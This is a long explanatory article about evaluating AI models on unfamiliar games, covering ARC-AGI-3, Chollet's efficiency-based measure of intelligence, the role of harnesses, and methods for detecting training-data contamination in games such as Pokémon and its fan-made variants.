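# Testing frontier AI models on games they have not seen before

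## What novel-game tests are and why models are given them

A novel-game test is an evaluation in which an AI model plays a game whose rules, mechanics or goals it has not met before. Researchers use these tests to find out whether a model can explore an unfamiliar setting, work out how it behaves, plan, and learn from failure, or whether its successes elsewhere rest mainly on its training data. Most of the models tested are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text, and often images, to produce text in reply to users. The best-known test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests and runs competitions on them. The best score under the foundation's minimal setup was 0.50% at release in spring 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and 62.7% on 3 September 2026, according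 to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text, or text and pictures, and returns text, so a separate program has to connect it to the game. The program sends the model a description of the current state, the model replies with an action, and the program carries out the action and sends back the new state. This repeats until the model wins, loses or uses up the actions the testers allow.

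Tests describe games to models in several forms. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, sent each chess position as one line of text in a standard notation and asked for the strongest move. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, used games for the Game Boy, a handheld console, and gave the model the screen image and a choice of seven buttons. In ARC-AGI-3, the model receives a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, and a whole number from 0 to 15 represents each cell's colour, according to ARC Prize's technical documentation, *Game Schema*. The model also receives five short sentences of instructions, which state that this is a game, that the aim is to win and how to submit an action, but not what counts as winning.

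Ashok and colleagues describe such a game as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the game is in some state *s*, and the player sees an observation *o*, which may leave out part of *s*, and chooses an action *a*. The game then moves to a new state *s′* with a probability *T(s, a, s′)* that depends only on *s* and *a*. A player new to the game does not know *T*, and in the harder tests does not know which states count as a win either.

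In this field, an environment is one complete game, including its rules. A level is a stage of an environment that ends when the player meets its win condition. A world model is the player's working account of the rules, good enough to predict what an action will do. In the notation above, it is an estimate of *T*. Engineers also use the term for a neural network trained at length on video recordings to predict the next frame. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that tests should instead measure how quickly a player builds and corrects its account of the rules in an unfamiliar environment.

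The program between model and game is part of the harness, the software that shows the model the game, stores its memory, gives it tools and passes on its actions. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues ran a competition for Pokémon-playing systems in 2025. Their paper, *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2026), compares harnesses on five points: how they present the state of the game, which tools they offer (a route-finder, for example), what memory they keep, what feedback they return, and whether the model has been fine-tuned, or trained further, for the task. A harness can do very little, or it can do a good part of the playing. In the competition, no frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) made more than trivial progress through Pokémon Emerald without an elaborate harness.

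This is also why the well-known Pokémon runs of 2025 cannot be used to rank the models behind them. Karten and colleagues report that Claude used 35,000 actions on a small part of its game, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps. The runs used different games, harnesses and units of counting, and nobody can say how much of each result is due to the model. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the same question applies to their scores.

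### Why familiar games are weak tests

The training data of a language model contains a great deal about chess and Pokémon, including opening manuals, annotated games, walkthroughs and forum threads. A model may find a good move by reasoning or by recalling an answer, and the move looks the same either way. Researchers call the presence of a test's content, or close copies of it, in a model's training data contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) extends the definition to paraphrases, translations and discussions of the test items, so deleting exact copies does not remove all contamination. For a game, a walkthrough in the training data is enough to count. Ashok and colleagues found that frontier models answer questions about Pokémon Red almost perfectly but get under 30% right when asked how to progress through two fan-made Pokémon games.

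Chess allows a more controlled look at the difference, because its rules stay fixed while experimenters can make its positions as unusual as they like. Pleiss and colleagues tested 500 positions that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 reached after ten random moves by each side, and 500 made by scattering the kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board. The scattered positions are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data that developers trained or tuned the models on. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the well-known positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2% and 72.0%. These figures include answers that broke the required notation, which made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers, so not every answer counted as illegal was a failure to apply the rules of chess.

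A player who understands how a bishop moves should still know how it moves when the board looks odd, so illegal moves are stronger evidence than weak ones that a model has not grasped the rules. However, the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5 played much better with moderate reasoning, although its play in the scattered positions still lagged far behind. The study tested no people on the same boards and no model newer than Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

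Karten and colleagues defend testing models on familiar games. They argue that a model may have learned every Pokémon type table and damage formula and still have to apply that knowledge across hundreds of decisions against an opponent who hides information. A contaminated game can therefore still measure some abilities, such as sustaining a long plan, but it cannot show that the model could have worked out the game unaided.

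Programs that learned through play to beat people at Go, StarCraft or old Atari video games typically practised for millions or billions of steps in the same game they were tested on. Ying and colleagues attribute these programs' success to long optimisation within a fixed environment, which is weak evidence of how fast the programs would adapt to another. They also consider tests inadequate if they change only the colours, starting position or layout, since the rules stay the same. They define a novel game as one whose rules, mechanics, object properties or objectives are at first unknown or hidden, or change during play, so a new level of a known game does not qualify.

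Once people publish a game, descriptions of it reach the web and later the training data, so the game stops being new to models. Testers therefore keep a held-out set of games that neither the public nor the developers can see. ARC Prize has two such sets. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set through their makers' online interfaces, which carries a small risk of a leak, and it guards a fully private set more tightly. Ying and colleagues propose a process that keeps generating new games, because any fixed collection eventually becomes familiar.

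A game can also be new while its format is familiar. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and the model improved greatly on that test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a narrower gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move. On one that combined rules in a less usual way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and testers need to consider which aspects of a game are new to the model being tested.

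### An illustration: four unlabelled keys

In one invented example, the player sees a grid of five columns and five rows. A blue square sits in the bottom left corner, and grey cells fill the bottom two rows of the middle column. An empty orange outline the size of one cell sits at the right-hand edge, in the third row from the bottom. The player has four keys, labelled only 1 to 4, and no stated goal. Real tests are similar. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, and ARC Prize's documentation lists numbered actions whose effects change from game to game.

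The player presses key 1, and the blue square moves one cell to the right. The player presses key 1 again and nothing happens; the square is now next to a grey cell. Key 2 moves the square up and key 3 moves it left. Key 4 turns it orange, and a second press turns it blue again. These six presses were exploration, which means taking actions to learn how the environment works rather than to win. Ying and colleagues compare good exploration to designing experiments, in which the player looks for the action whose outcome will best distinguish between two competing ideas about the rules.

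The player builds its world model from the six results. Keys 1, 2 and 3 move the square right, up and left, grey cells block it, and key 4 changes its colour. The player must combine the results to learn that no key moves the square down, so a square that climbs too high can never come back. This step is called modelling, and it produces predictions about presses the player has not yet made.

So far the player doesn't know what to aim for and has to choose a target without being told one, which is called goal-setting. The outline is the same size as the square and has no other evident use, so the player guesses that the square belongs inside it. Knowing what every key does would not rule out other goals, such as avoiding the outline or visiting every cell.

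The square is now in the first column, second row. Before pressing another key, the player works out that one press of key 2 will move the square up to the outline's row, clear of the grey cells, and that four presses of key 1 will then move it across to the outline. The player also works out that a second press of key 2 would be fatal. This is planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions towards a goal by working out their consequences beforehand. The player makes the five presses and the square enters the outline, but the grid flashes and the square is back in its starting corner, blue, with the level unsolved.

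The player reviews its first attempt. The route worked, so something else was wrong. The outline is orange, the square was blue, and key 4, which had seemed to be decoration, changes the colour. On the second attempt the player moves up twice, presses key 4 and moves right four times, and a new grid appears. Self-reflection means reviewing one's own earlier play, finding what went wrong and changing strategy because of it. Pressing keys at random until something worked would not count, even with the same result.

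The win does not prove the player's theory. The first attempt took eleven presses and the second took seven, so a hidden limit of ten presses would explain the outcome just as well as a rule about colour. If the theory is wrong, the next level may reveal that.

The five abilities need separate names because a player can have one and lack the next. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which each scored under 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. It found a common failure that its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls "True Local Effect, False World Model". The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives an example in which a model notices that an action rotates an object but does not work out what the rotation is for. In the invented game, a player making this error would find that key 4 changes the colour but never connect the change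 with the orange outline. Newer models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, so these results illustrate a type of error but don't show what current models can do.

A player that understands the keys perfectly but has the wrong goal will plan a perfect route to the wrong cell. A player with the right goal may still climb to the fourth row and get stuck. The ARC Prize Foundation's four components are exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, which includes correcting course. But a player can adjust well within one attempt and carry nothing over to the next, so self-reflection needs its own test.

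### The evidence and the questions it can answer

A final score reflects all five abilities, as well as what the model already knew and what the harness did for it, so researchers need other tests to separate these factors. Quizzes and altered versions of familiar games can show how much a model knew before it played. Invented and generated games can show whether it still plays well when that knowledge no longer helps. Neither kind of test shows whether a score is high or low, so researchers also compare models with people. Ashok and colleagues compare them with a child playing a first Pokémon game, who learns to move a character, then the maps, then the uses of the many items, just by playing. If people manage a game easily on first contact and a model does not, the game's difficulty is a poor explanation for the model's failure.

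Action-by-action records of play help testers work out why a model failed, because testers can see where it formed an idea and where it dropped one. To learn how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the software around it, called the harness, experimenters keep the model fixed and change the harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes such an experiment with the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retained the model's earlier reasoning between turns and compressed long histories, whereas the usual setup discards the oldest messages. Narrower experiments test one ability, for instance by giving a model several attempts at the same game and checking whether the later ones go better.

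None of these methods can show why success in a small invented world should count as evidence of ability elsewhere. That requires an argument about what intelligence is and how a test could measure it.

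## What playing a new game can show in theory

The case for testing AI models on unfamiliar games grew out of disappointment with familiar ones. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a machine would need most of human reasoning to play chess well. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, in 1997, but neither the program nor its methods proved much use beyond similar board games. François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, built a theory of testing on this lesson in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, whereas a machine can play equally well without that ability.

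Chollet describes two ways developers can give a system skill at a task. They can build in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or have the system practise an enormous amount, which he calls experience. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of many situations and, in a new situation, returns the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything else. OpenAI Five, a real system, practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

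### Chollet's measure

Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this measure.

To make this exact he uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity of an object, *H*, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and *H(a | b)* is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when it receives *b* as input. Let *S* be the shortest program that plays a game well enough, *T* the shortest program that would have played the practice rounds perfectly, and *I* the system before any practice. Chollet then defines the following quantities, each as a proportion of the length of *S*:

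- Priors: *P* = [*H(S)* − *H(S | I)*] / *H(S)*. This is the part of the solution that the system already holds.
- Experience: *E* is the part that practice supplies. Chollet adds it up step by step and counts only information that is relevant and new to the system.
- Generalisation difficulty: *GD* = *H(S | T, I)* / *H(S)*. This is the part still missing when the starting system and the simplest perfect solution to the practice rounds are both available.

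In simplified form, one game contributes

skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

to the score. Chollet weights each contribution by how much the tester values the game and averages over all the games in question. He also averages over the different courses that practice might take, so a system that learns the game only some of the time gets less credit.

Generalisation difficulty measures how much the shortest program that wins every practice level must change to win the test levels. Suppose the exit is on the right in every practice level of a maze game, so the shortest winning program is "go right". If the exit can be anywhere in the test levels, that program needs many changes and the difficulty is high. If the exit is always on the right there too, the program needs no changes, so the difficulty is zero and the system scores zero however often it wins.

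In an invented example, the shortest good program for a game is 1,000 bits long, and two systems learn to win equally often. System A starts with 200 of those bits, gains 300 from practice and faces a difficulty of 0.5. System B starts with 600 bits, also gains 300 from practice and faces a difficulty of 0.1. System A scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and system B scores 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, a difference that a tester who compared only wins would miss.

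Nobody can calculate these values for a real model. Chollet discusses finding a computable approximation, but he considers it impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to what testers need to control. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test that keeps one part of the formula, experience, and measures it by the number of actions a player needs to finish a game it has not seen before. The test's designers try to equalise priors through their choice of games and do not include them in the score. Reasoning steps and tool calls do not count as actions, so a model can think for as long as its budget lasts without losing points.

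A good result on a new game can count as evidence of efficient learning even for someone who thinks intelligence includes much more. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet claims little more than this. He presents his definition as one of many valid ones and defends it as useful for research.

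### New to the system and new to its developer

Chollet defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones, and he distinguishes two kinds. System-centric generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations it has not met. Developer-aware generalisation is its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has met, which amounts to treating the developer as part of the system.

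The difference matters because developers can do the thinking in advance. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans knew the type of puzzle and could build a method for it into the program, so Chollet credits such successes to the developer. He has a similar objection to tests that use unseen levels of a known game. The levels are new to the program, but its developers have the software that generates them and can produce as many practice levels as they like.

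Developers of language models rarely write a method for a particular game, but they do choose the training data. They can have a model invent tasks of a certain kind, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning and repeat the process many times. ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its two earlier tests, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to particular numbers, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the model was trained on large numbers of generated tasks, since it could have learned the colours from published puzzles and online discussion.

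Game researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *METAGAME* (1992), Pell objected that people did most of the analysis built into game-playing programs, which made it hard to judge how general any method was. He proposed a contest in which a publicly available program generates new games within a known class, and the competing programs receive the rules and play one another. Pell's *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes a generator that varies the board size and the pieces' complexity and movement. In his dissertation, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), he reasoned that if a program plays unknown games well without human help, that is evidence that the program, not its designer, analysed each game.

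The idea became a regular competition in 2005, when Genesereth, Love and Pell's *General Game Playing* introduced an open contest run by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, with a $10,000 prize. Entrants could not prepare an algorithm for a specific game because their programs received the rules only just before play began. The General Video Game AI competition applied the same principle to video games. Chollet mentions it with approval because it tests programs on unseen games to measure learning or planning rather than special-purpose skill.

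These contests were designed so that nobody could win by building a program for a single game. The programs in Pell's contest and in General Game Playing received the rules in writing, so the contests could show how well a program used unfamiliar rules, but not whether it could have discovered them.

### Hidden rules and a supply of new games

Chollet suggested in 2019 that researchers could turn ordinary video games into tests of intelligence. A developer trains a system on a game, and an independent arbiter secretly makes variants that the simplest program able to play the original perfectly would not play perfectly. The score depends on how much experience the system needs to reach a set standard on each variant. In Chollet's example, a system trains on Dota 2 and then has to learn League of Legends, a different game of the same type.

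Ying and colleagues, with Chollet among them, do not count new levels as novel games, because a player can carry its world model from one level to the next, while hidden or changing rules force it to build a world model or repair one. They express this as a process of updating beliefs:

*P(Ω | e)* ∝ *P(e | Ω₁)* *P(Ω₁ | Ω₂)* *P(Ω₂ | Ω₃)* …

Here *e* is what the player has observed and *Ω* is its world model, which has several layers. *Ω₁* is the player's account of this particular game, and the higher layers hold more general beliefs. Under the formula, an account of the game becomes more probable if it fits the observations and agrees with what the player believes about games and objects in general. In the invented game with four unlabelled keys, "key 4 changes the colour" belongs to *Ω₁*, and "solid things block movement" belongs to a higher layer. Both beliefs still hold on a new level.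 In a new game, the player has to replace the belief about key 4, but the one about solid things may still help. If the rules change during play, the player also has to notice that its account of the game is no longer true.

A player may not need such a model. Ying and colleagues concede that a very large system might adapt surprisingly well by extending patterns from varied training data, without any structured account of the environment, and they call this an open empirical question. A win on a new game is therefore more direct evidence that the player adapted than that it built a world model to do so.

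Ying and colleagues want a process that keeps producing games, since the novelty of each one is "ephemeral". They suggest changing the environment, number of players, mechanics or objective of an existing game, combining two games, or asking language models to write new ones. Using language models would save a great deal of work; the paper cites a study whose researchers made 120 variants of grid games such as tic-tac-toe by hand. People would still need to play the results, because an automatic process can easily produce games that run properly but that nobody can learn.

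Chollet warned in a 2019 paper that if one fixed program generates every game, an AI developer only has to work out that program, which is probably simple because a person wrote it. Pell's public generator had this weakness by design. Chollet suggests a generator that keeps learning, invents tasks that are new and difficult but solvable for its current test-takers, and draws material from an outside source such as the real world. He does not specify who would check that tasks the generator classes as new are also new by other standards.

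ARC Prize's designers checked the novelty of games in ARC-AGI-3 by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions joined together. If so, they considered the games too alike. Suppose each separate solution is 400 lines long, for a total of 800. The pair fails if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both. If the shortest shared program has 480 lines, the pair passes, although solving both games takes only 80 more lines than solving the first. Chollet's paper has a finer measure, the proportion of the second game's solution that the first game's solution does not supply, which here would be about 0.2.

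The 50% rule is lenient. If both separate solutions are as short as possible, a program that solves both games can't be shorter than the longer of the two. A pair then fails only if the two solutions have equal length and one program of that length solves both games. The solutions that people or models write in practice are somewhat longer than necessary, so the check will catch more pairs than this, but it mainly filters out near-copies. It also compares the games only with one another. To keep them distinct from games that may be in a model's training data, the designers rely on their own judgement to avoid similarities with existing video games.

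### Objections to the theory

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) argue against the idea that ARC puzzles measure intelligence. They work at Lab42, an institute that ran ARC contests in 2022 and 2023. They wrote the paper after OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. They argue that the tasks, however varied they look, all require the solver to find a combination of operations, drawn from a small, finite set, that turns each example input into its output. Because the examples include the answers, the solver can test any number of combinations before submitting an answer. They estimate that o3 used about $346,000 of computing power, or $3,460 a task, and attribute its score to a massive search of this kind. Most problems outside such puzzles do not allow this search because a wrong attempt has consequences, as when pressing the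 wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink.

Pell anticipated part of this in the 1990s, when he warned that a naive but fast program might beat more sophisticated ones because his class of games was still restricted. The cost argument is now weaker. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $1.88 a task. That low cost makes expensive search an unlikely explanation for newer scores, but it does not show that the models reason better, since training on very similar tasks would also reduce the search they need.

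Interactive games partly answer the objection. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has no worked examples to check its ideas against and doesn't know the goal, so it has to work out what the problem is, a step that Pfister and Jud say ARC-AGI-1 left out. Each trial also uses an action and lowers the score. But once an AI model has a good world model, it can search it without lowering its score, because the test counts only actions in the game. Whether this is a defect depends on what the test is for. Searching a correct world model is planning, one of the abilities testers want to see, and the AI model first had to build that world model from a limited number of actions. The narrow format is a more serious problem. Every ARC-AGI-3 game uses a coloured grid and a handful of actions, so developers can still train models on large numbers of similar games.

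Researchers also dispute the use of core knowledge, the term in developmental psychology for the assumptions about the world that people seem to be born with. Chollet lists four groups: objects and elementary physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He wants tests to assume these and nothing that people learn later, such as language or arrows. Pfister and Jud reply that core knowledge is basic only from a human point of view and conveys "a very particular view of the world". They also find the list incomplete because it omits the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which several ARC-AGI-1 tasks use. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled which assumptions are innate and that ARC may not capture them well. The list for ARC-AGI-3 is slightly different, with gravity, momentum and bouncing but no separate entry for numbers.

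Chollet still defends using humans as the frame of reference, arguing that every form of intelligence, including ours, works only within some range of problems. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route. He concludes that no absolute scale exists and that human problems are the only range researchers can sensibly assess at present. Ying and colleagues give the more practical reason that if ordinary people can learn a game, researchers can compare the model with them directly and have some protection against arbitrary rules.

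Pfister and Jud disagree, arguing that testers can set a goal in any world as long as they can measure how far a system achieves it. They outline a test of ten unknown worlds, which might include a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and a simulated Mars where a robot has to build housing for astronauts. They accept that people would still have to imagine these worlds and run them on existing computers, and that much of the test still has to be specified and built. Without human players, it would be hard to tell whether a system failed because it learns poorly or because the world gave it too little to learn from. The human frame seems the better choice for now, if testers describe their results as evidence of human-like adaptation and not of intelligence in general.

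The most basic objection, that no game is new in every respect, is true. Chollet himself relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A learner therefore needs assumptions that suit the problems it will meet, and it could not learn a game that shared nothing with its earlier experience. Only the part of the game on which success depends has to be new. This is hard to ensure for language models, because a model trained on much of the internet has read about thousands of games. Chollet wrote that testers should not use a test like his on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. The designers' best reply is that only relevant knowledge counts in the formula, and that they remove words, numbers and recognisable pictures to make most of what a model has read irrelevant.

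Nobody can verify how much relevant knowledge remains, but testers can still draw some conclusions from the formula without measuring it. Extra relevant knowledge raises *P* and lowers *GD*, and both changes reduce a system's score. If a model starts with at least as much relevant knowledge as a person and still needs more practice to reach the same standard, it is the less efficient learner. This conclusion does not hold if the model lacks something that people have, such as a sense of space, or cannot see the game properly. If the model needs less practice than a person, it may be the better learner or it may have known more at the start. Early results on ARC-AGI-3, when every model scored below 1%, belong to the first, simpler case. As scores rise, it becomes harder to ignore what a model knew beforehand.

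## What models already know about familiar games

A model that has read a walkthrough of a game can play well without learning much during play, so testers need to estimate what it knew at the start. Developers of leading models keep most of their training data private, so testers usually cannot search it and look for indirect signs of contamination instead. They ask the model about the game, compare its play on a famous game and an obscure variant, or check whether newer models improve more on tasks with public solutions than on tasks whose solutions the testers have withheld.

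### Asking the model about the game

*FlashAdventure* (2025), a test that uses 34 browser adventure games, included a quiz of ten questions about specific situations in five of the games, such as the combination of a padlock. The researchers compared the models' answers with a walkthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered none correctly, and GPT-4o gave partly correct answers to three. For a street scene in a Sherlock Holmes game, GPT-4o correctly mentioned a boy in the street and a newspaper the player could get, but it suggested buying the paper in a shop, when the boy supplies it. Ten questions are too few to measure contamination precisely, and newer models have since replaced both models.

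The quiz by Ashok and colleagues, from September 2026, is 40 times as long and covers recent models. It has 100 short questions about each of four Game Boy games. Pokémon Red and Pokémon Crystal are official releases that players have documented for decades. Fans made Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism by altering the code of Red and Crystal. They kept the controls and screen format but replaced the map and story and added new types of Pokémon. The questions cover facts a player needs to progress, such as which item identifies the ghosts in Pokémon Tower. The researchers gave the models each question separately, with only the name of the game and no web search, and marked the answers by hand.

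| Game | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 60% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Crystal (official) | 61% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Brown (fan-made) | 8% | 13% | 8% | 29% |
| Prism (fan-made) | 16% | 15% | 16% | 29% |

Every model scored between 48.5 and 83 percentage points lower on the fan-made games than on the official ones. The differences between models also shrank. Claude Opus 5 beat Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, by about 35 points on the official games, but the two scored the same on the fan-made ones. When the researchers had a language model mark the answers instead, most scores fell but the pattern remained. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got 91% on Red and 13% on Brown.

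Models scored low on the fan-made games, but above zero. Some material about these games is available, since the researchers wrote the Prism questions from a walkthrough. A model could also guess some answers from the conventions of the series. The researchers did not give the quiz to a control group, such as people who know only the official games, so it is unclear how many answers can be guessed this way. The fan-made games are therefore much less contaminated than the official ones, but Ashok and colleagues cannot rule out contamination entirely.

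Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, showed a model screenshots of games and asked it to name each game and describe its mechanics. The paper identifies the model only as a representative one, with Gemini as an example. The screenshots came from twelve games they had built in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial toolkit for making 3D games, mainly to track improvement over repeated attempts. They had searched the web beforehand to avoid names, rules and task descriptions that already appeared there. For comparison, they asked the same questions about three older collections: *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which has six famous games, Orak, which has twelve, and *BALROG* (2024) by Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, which has six, including the dungeon game NetHack.

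The model recognised all the games in *lmgame-Bench* and Orak, four of the six in *BALROG*, and none of the twelve new games. It described the mechanics of every game in the older collections and of six of the new ones. Lin and colleagues treat these descriptions as a measure of how far rules have leaked into the training data. However, the model may have inferred the new games' mechanics from the screenshots, since a picture of platforms above a gap suggests a jumping game to anyone who has seen one before. The recognition question is therefore the better test of contamination. The mechanics question is still useful, because a player who can guess the rules from a screenshot has less to discover.

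All these quizzes can miss knowledge that a model has but doesn't produce when asked a particular question. A model might fail to name a game from a screenshot and still recall the right move while playing. Quizzes also don't measure how much the knowledge helps. Finding that out requires watching the model play.

### Playing a famous game and an obscure variant

Ashok and colleagues had the same system play Pokémon Red and Pokémon Brown. The system used Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was not among the four models that took the quiz, in an elaborate harness that read the game only from the screen. One part of the harness chose short tasks and kept a map, notes and a list of goals, and another part carried out the tasks. The researchers told the system the name of the game and ten milestones (getting a first Pokémon, winning each of the eight badges and becoming champion), but not how to reach them.

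In Red, the system's prior knowledge was obvious from the first screen. It planned to leave the starting town to trigger a scene with Professor Oak, which nothing on the screen had suggested. Within 100 rounds of planning and acting, it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival, walked to the next city, collected a parcel for the professor and taken it back to his laboratory. There its long-term memory failed, and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon although it already had one. It had passed several early story events, but only one of the ten milestones.

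In Brown, the system left its house, visited other houses in the starting town and talked to the people inside. The player gets a first Pokémon by walking south to the neighbouring town, but the system never tried to leave town during its first 100 steps and then got stuck in a loop. Similarly, the system quickly got its first Pokémon in Crystal, an official game, but never got one in Prism, a fan-made game.

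The contrast is good evidence that recall helped in Red, because the system wrote down an event before seeing any sign of it. It is weaker evidence of how much recall helped, because Brown's opening is harder in one respect. Its first Pokémon is in another town, whereas in Red the professor meets the player at the edge of the starting town. The harness's map also contains only places the system has already visited, so the system could not plan a route to a town it had only heard about. A system with a better method of exploring might have left Brown's starting town without any prior knowledge. In Red, knowing the story made up for this weakness, so a tester who looked only at Red would have overestimated how well the system explores.

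Ashok and colleagues also tested whether a system can gain by practice what it does not know beforehand. They wrote 500 short tasks, such as unlocking a door or winning a fight, in ten games from five Game Boy series. A system could practise on the first game of each series, without instructions, demonstrations or scores, and then attempted tasks in that game and in another game of the series. Without practice, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. The researchers then applied three methods of improvement to Gemma 4 31B, which started at 40.7%:

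- They trained a neural network to predict the next screen for each possible button, and the model chose the most promising prediction. The predictions were too inaccurate to help, and task completion fell by 3.4% of its starting value.
- The model invented its own tasks, practised them and judged whether it had succeeded, and the researchers trained a copy on the attempts it had judged successful. Completion fell to 22.6%, with larger losses in the games it had not practised. The researchers suspect that the model often misjudged its own attempts.
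- A separate program explored the game in search of screens unlike those it had already seen, and the model wrote a guide from the most unusual sequences. Completion rose to 41.5%.

The third method worked well in some games. Completion in Bomberman Pocket rose from 72% to 88%, although the system had not practised that game. But results fell by a quarter in one of the two Deja Vu detective games and by more than a quarter in the other, so the average hardly moved. Note-taking during play did no better in Brown and Prism, where the system still did not get its first Pokémon. None of the methods reliably made up for not having read about a game. The researchers did not test them on the strongest models of 2026, so the results do not show how much those models could learn.

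### Disguising a famous game

*lmgame-Bench* uses famous games but tries to make them harder to recognise. One is Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player finds contradictions in witnesses' statements. Fans have published transcripts of its dialogue, and models whose text matched the transcripts more closely in meaning also tended to play better. The researchers then masked names, reworded the dialogue and required the models to reason before answering. The correlation disappeared, and the ranking of the models now followed ratings of how well they had reasoned.

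This suggests that recall influenced the original ranking, but the evidence has two weaknesses. A more capable model may both remember more text and play better, so memory and performance would correlate somewhat even if recall gave no advantage. The researchers also both disguised the text and required more reasoning, and either change could have altered the ranking.

To test whether they already knew Super Mario Bros, models were asked to put shuffled pictures from its first level in order. A few did moderately well, but this did not predict how far they got in the game. Even a good result would not have proved that a model knew the level, because it could order some of the pictures by following Mario's movement.

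The researchers did not check Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, arguing that these games have so many possible positions that overlap with the training data is negligible. That argument is reasonable for positions, but advice on how to play Tetris or 2048 is easy to find online and applies to positions nobody has seen before. The models in these experiments, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier. The more recent screenshot test by Lin and colleagues indicates that the undisguised games are still easy to recognise.

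### Comparing public and withheld tasks

Testers can also compare how much successive models improve on tasks with public solutions and on tasks without them. If newer models trained on the public solutions, they should improve more on the tasks those solutions cover. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the related skill of building games. Models work in Roblox Studio, the editor for the online game platform Roblox, and receive requests such as making all the lights in a school start switched on. The researchers tested 13 models on 84 main tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

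They had published solutions to 38 of the tasks and withheld solutions to the other 46. For each of four families of models, they calculated the gap between the pass rates on the two groups, then measured how the gap changed from an older model to a newer one. In an invented example, an older model passes 50% of the tasks with public solutions and 45% of the others, and its successor passes 62% and 50%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 12, and the extra 7 points could be due to contamination. Comparing changes in the gap accounts for any difference in difficulty between the two groups from the start, but it assumes that without contamination a better model would gain equally on both.

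The gap widened in two families and narrowed in the other two. The average change was −1.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0, so Turkel and colleagues found no consistent evidence of contamination. However, the interval is wide, and the Claude, GPT and GLM families each improved by only about 6 points overall between the two generations, so the test could miss a contamination effect nearly as large as that improvement.

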